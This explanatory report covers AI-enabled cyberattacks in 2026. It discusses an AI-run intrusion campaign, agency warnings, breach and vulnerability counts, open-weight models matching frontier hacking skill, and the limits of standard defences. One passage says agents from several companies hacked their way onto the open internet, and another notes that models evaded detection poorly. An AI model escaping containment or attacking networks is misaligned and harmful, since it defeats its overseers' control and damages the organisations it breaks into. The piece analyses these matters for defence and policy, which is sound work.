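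The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the AI's share of the work, not its success rate. People still made the main decisions, and the attackers compromised at least a handful of their targets. Sevan Hayrapet, a security researcher quoted by AI Risk Explorer, thought the AI's effect was marginal for a group with a state's resources, and expected the real uplift to come when groups with fewer resources could do the same.

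Anthropic could investigate the campaign because the attackers used its service. It shared what it learned with the affected organisations and expanded its detection systems. AI Risk Explorer suggests that other campaigns may already have been using Chinese or open models, in which case the public record leaves out the most careful attackers.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In one set of tests, language models used a research toolkit that turned their general instructions into specific commands. They took over 5 of 10 simulated networks completely and 4 partly. Without the toolkit, they failed almost entirely. Better freely available tools could therefore increase attacks even if the models stayed the same.

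### The warnings and attacks of 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that advanced hacking models would soon be widely available despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. They cited no secret evidence, and their reasoning was close to what outside experts were already saying publicly.

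The agencies' forecast about availability was right, since Fasano and colleagues judged by late September that malicious actors had models similar to Mythos Preview. But the agencies gave no figure for how much damage the spread of this capability would do.

CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations issued a similar warning on 27 August in an open letter urging stronger defences. Some signatories sell the models and security services that defenders would buy, so they have a commercial interest in the warning as well as relevant knowledge.

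On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used software that was designed for red-team tests and lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. The attackers combined this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

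The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run at scale. This is mainly what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift.

One such tool, Artex, is open-source software released in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were misusing it within weeks, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count of publicly visible Artex control panels between June and late November came to 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers rather than attackers, but the count suggests that withdrawing a free tool does little to stop its use once people have copies.

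On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, including against governments and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations.

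The FBI named no victims and did not say how many attacks occurred, so its warning provides no basis for estimating losses. ThreatRoundup also reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. These reports are consistent with the NCSC's earlier assessment that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

People can easily attribute too much disruption to AI. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, technology failures had disrupted Microsoft's services and several US agencies, including the National Security Agency. Skinner notes that officials blamed most of these failures on technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

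### What the counts measure

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) describes one of the sharpest increases on record. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, at least eight times the spring rate of fewer than 200 a month.

Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access, and it measures reports rather than losses. One break-in at a company that stores data for many others could produce many reports, and a report may arrive well after the breach. The increase is large enough to be worrying, but it doesn't show that damage also rose eightfold.

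The number of known vulnerabilities has grown more slowly. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws.

If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4 per cent, the number exploited doubles when the number of recorded flaws doubles. For 2026 it would be about 1,400. Defenders may still be better off than this count suggests, because finding a flaw is the first step in repairing it, and a recorded flaw is no longer a secret that only an attacker knows.

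UK officials saw less sign of increased exploitation. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by early November experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discoveries. The two accounts may not conflict, because VulnCheck's percentage counts the flaws attackers use, not how often they use them. Attackers might also be targeting old flaws more often while leaving most of the newly found ones alone, which would fit the NCSC's later report.

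The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because AI could now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years. The title of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

### What happened after open models caught up

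Open-weight models have now reached the level of ability that Greenblatt had in mind, though later than in the imagined release. As recently as July, a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

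Since then, GLM-5.3 has reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview in building exploits, and AISI has found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to the slightly stronger Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's test networks cost about $42 each, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). A real attack would cost more, because the attacker would also have to choose targets, avoid the police and make money from the break-in. But an individual professional can now afford the computing needed to run such a model.

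The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported began around the time GLM-5.3 became available, and the agency partly blamed cheap open models. But tools such as Artex also spread in the same months. Since the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, they may not have needed a model as good as Mythos Preview.

No loss on the scale Greenblatt predicted is publicly known so far. A loss of $100 billion within a few months would be ten times the loss from NotPetya and would be hard to miss. Its absence is some evidence against the idea that an open model of this class quickly causes a catastrophe.

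It is much weaker evidence about the release that Greenblatt described. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing had given defenders a head start of about five months. In February, attackers with the same ability would have faced software with many more unpatched flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have also been public for only a few weeks, so criminals have had little time to build an operation around them.

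Losses that build up slowly could also take time to appear in the statistics. Economists published the first systematic estimate of NotPetya's cost about three years after the attack. If open models are making thousands of small thefts a little easier, the effect will appear late in annual statistics, and the cause may not appear at all.

### The case for ordinary defences

Many security specialists think that established practices can prevent most of the harm, and their best evidence comes from the attacks. The NCSC said that following its standard advice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools were also "noisy", meaning that defenders could easily detect their activity.

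The Five Eyes agencies gave similar advice in June and identified five weaknesses that AI would be especially good at exploiting. The remedies in this table are standard, and the last column is a judgement about whether each would still help against an attacker with a zero-day.

| Weakness | Ordinary remedy | Would it help against a zero-day? |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems | Replace them or isolate them from the rest of the network | Partly, because isolation limits how far an intruder can go |
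| Slow installation of patches | Install updates sooner | No, because no patch exists yet |
| Unnecessary connections to the internet | Disconnect systems that do not need them | Yes, if the attacker can no longer reach the flaw |
| Weak control over accounts and permissions | Strengthen log-ins and limit what each account can do | Often, because the intruder gains less from each account |
| No plan for an incident | Prepare backups and rehearse recovery | Yes, by shortening the interruption |

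A model that finds new flaws therefore defeats only some of these measures. An attacker who gets into one machine through a zero-day still has to reach something valuable without being noticed, and good permissions and monitoring make that harder. This is one reason doubling the number of discovered flaws need not double the damage.

In September, several specialists criticised predictions of disaster that ignored such measures. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who rejected the reasoning that AI will be able to hack everything and therefore control everything. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, argued that AI companies could monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this would sacrifice some speed and capability.

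Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive, or how it would escape law enforcement.

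The same objection applies to Greenblatt's forecast, which does not describe the attacks that would together cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. This omission does not show that the forecast is wrong, but it is a good reason to give the figure less weight than one whose reasoning is published step by step.

Much of this September debate concerned AI systems acting on their own, after agents from several companies hacked their way on to the open internet. Some of the arguments do not apply to criminals. Matt Tait, who used to work for the UK's signals intelligence agency, said Anthropic's best models could not copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need machines that exist only in data centres. But criminals do not need an escaped model if a developer has published an equally useful one, because they can rent computers to run it.

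### The reply that attackers have not had the best models

The evidence that ordinary defences work comes from attacks that used cheap models and tools, mostly against weak targets. It does not show how well they would work against the strongest models without safeguards, because attackers are not known to have had unrestricted access to those models.

The best public evidence on this question comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke through in all 12 runs. AISI says the models found routes the range's designers had not intended, without human help.

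This weakens, but does not refute, the argument that better-defended organisations are safe. Zero Energy is one simulated network, and the NCSC's advice covers more than the controls on any single range. Real defenders can also respond once they notice an intruder, and evading detection has been the weakest skill of recent models. The NCSC warned that future attack tools may be harder to detect if their makers prioritise stealth.

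The agency's emphasis has changed slightly. In November it stressed that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The two positions are compatible, because basic security that would have stopped nearly all recent attacks may not be enough against the next generation of models.

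Organisations will also fail to prevent much of the harm that they could prevent. The NCSC complains that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed. Surnow expects small firms and foreign ones to suffer most, because they often cannot afford good security and AI companies have given the best defensive models mainly to large, important organisations. Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan smaller firms' networks for them, without giving those firms direct access to the model.

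According to Surnow, the time between the public disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Patching within two weeks used to be good practice, but a firm that does so now could install the patch more than twelve days after attacks begin.

David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Martin reports that AI-enabled attacks are likely to increase until those defences improve.

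The argument may become easier to settle in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro could not complete Zero Energy, so attackers using today's best open model probably cannot do what the Astra models did. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so if open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, an equally capable one would appear between March and June 2027. It could come sooner if a developer only has to match the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Organisations that already follow the standard advice would then face attackers who have that ability and no safeguards to get round.
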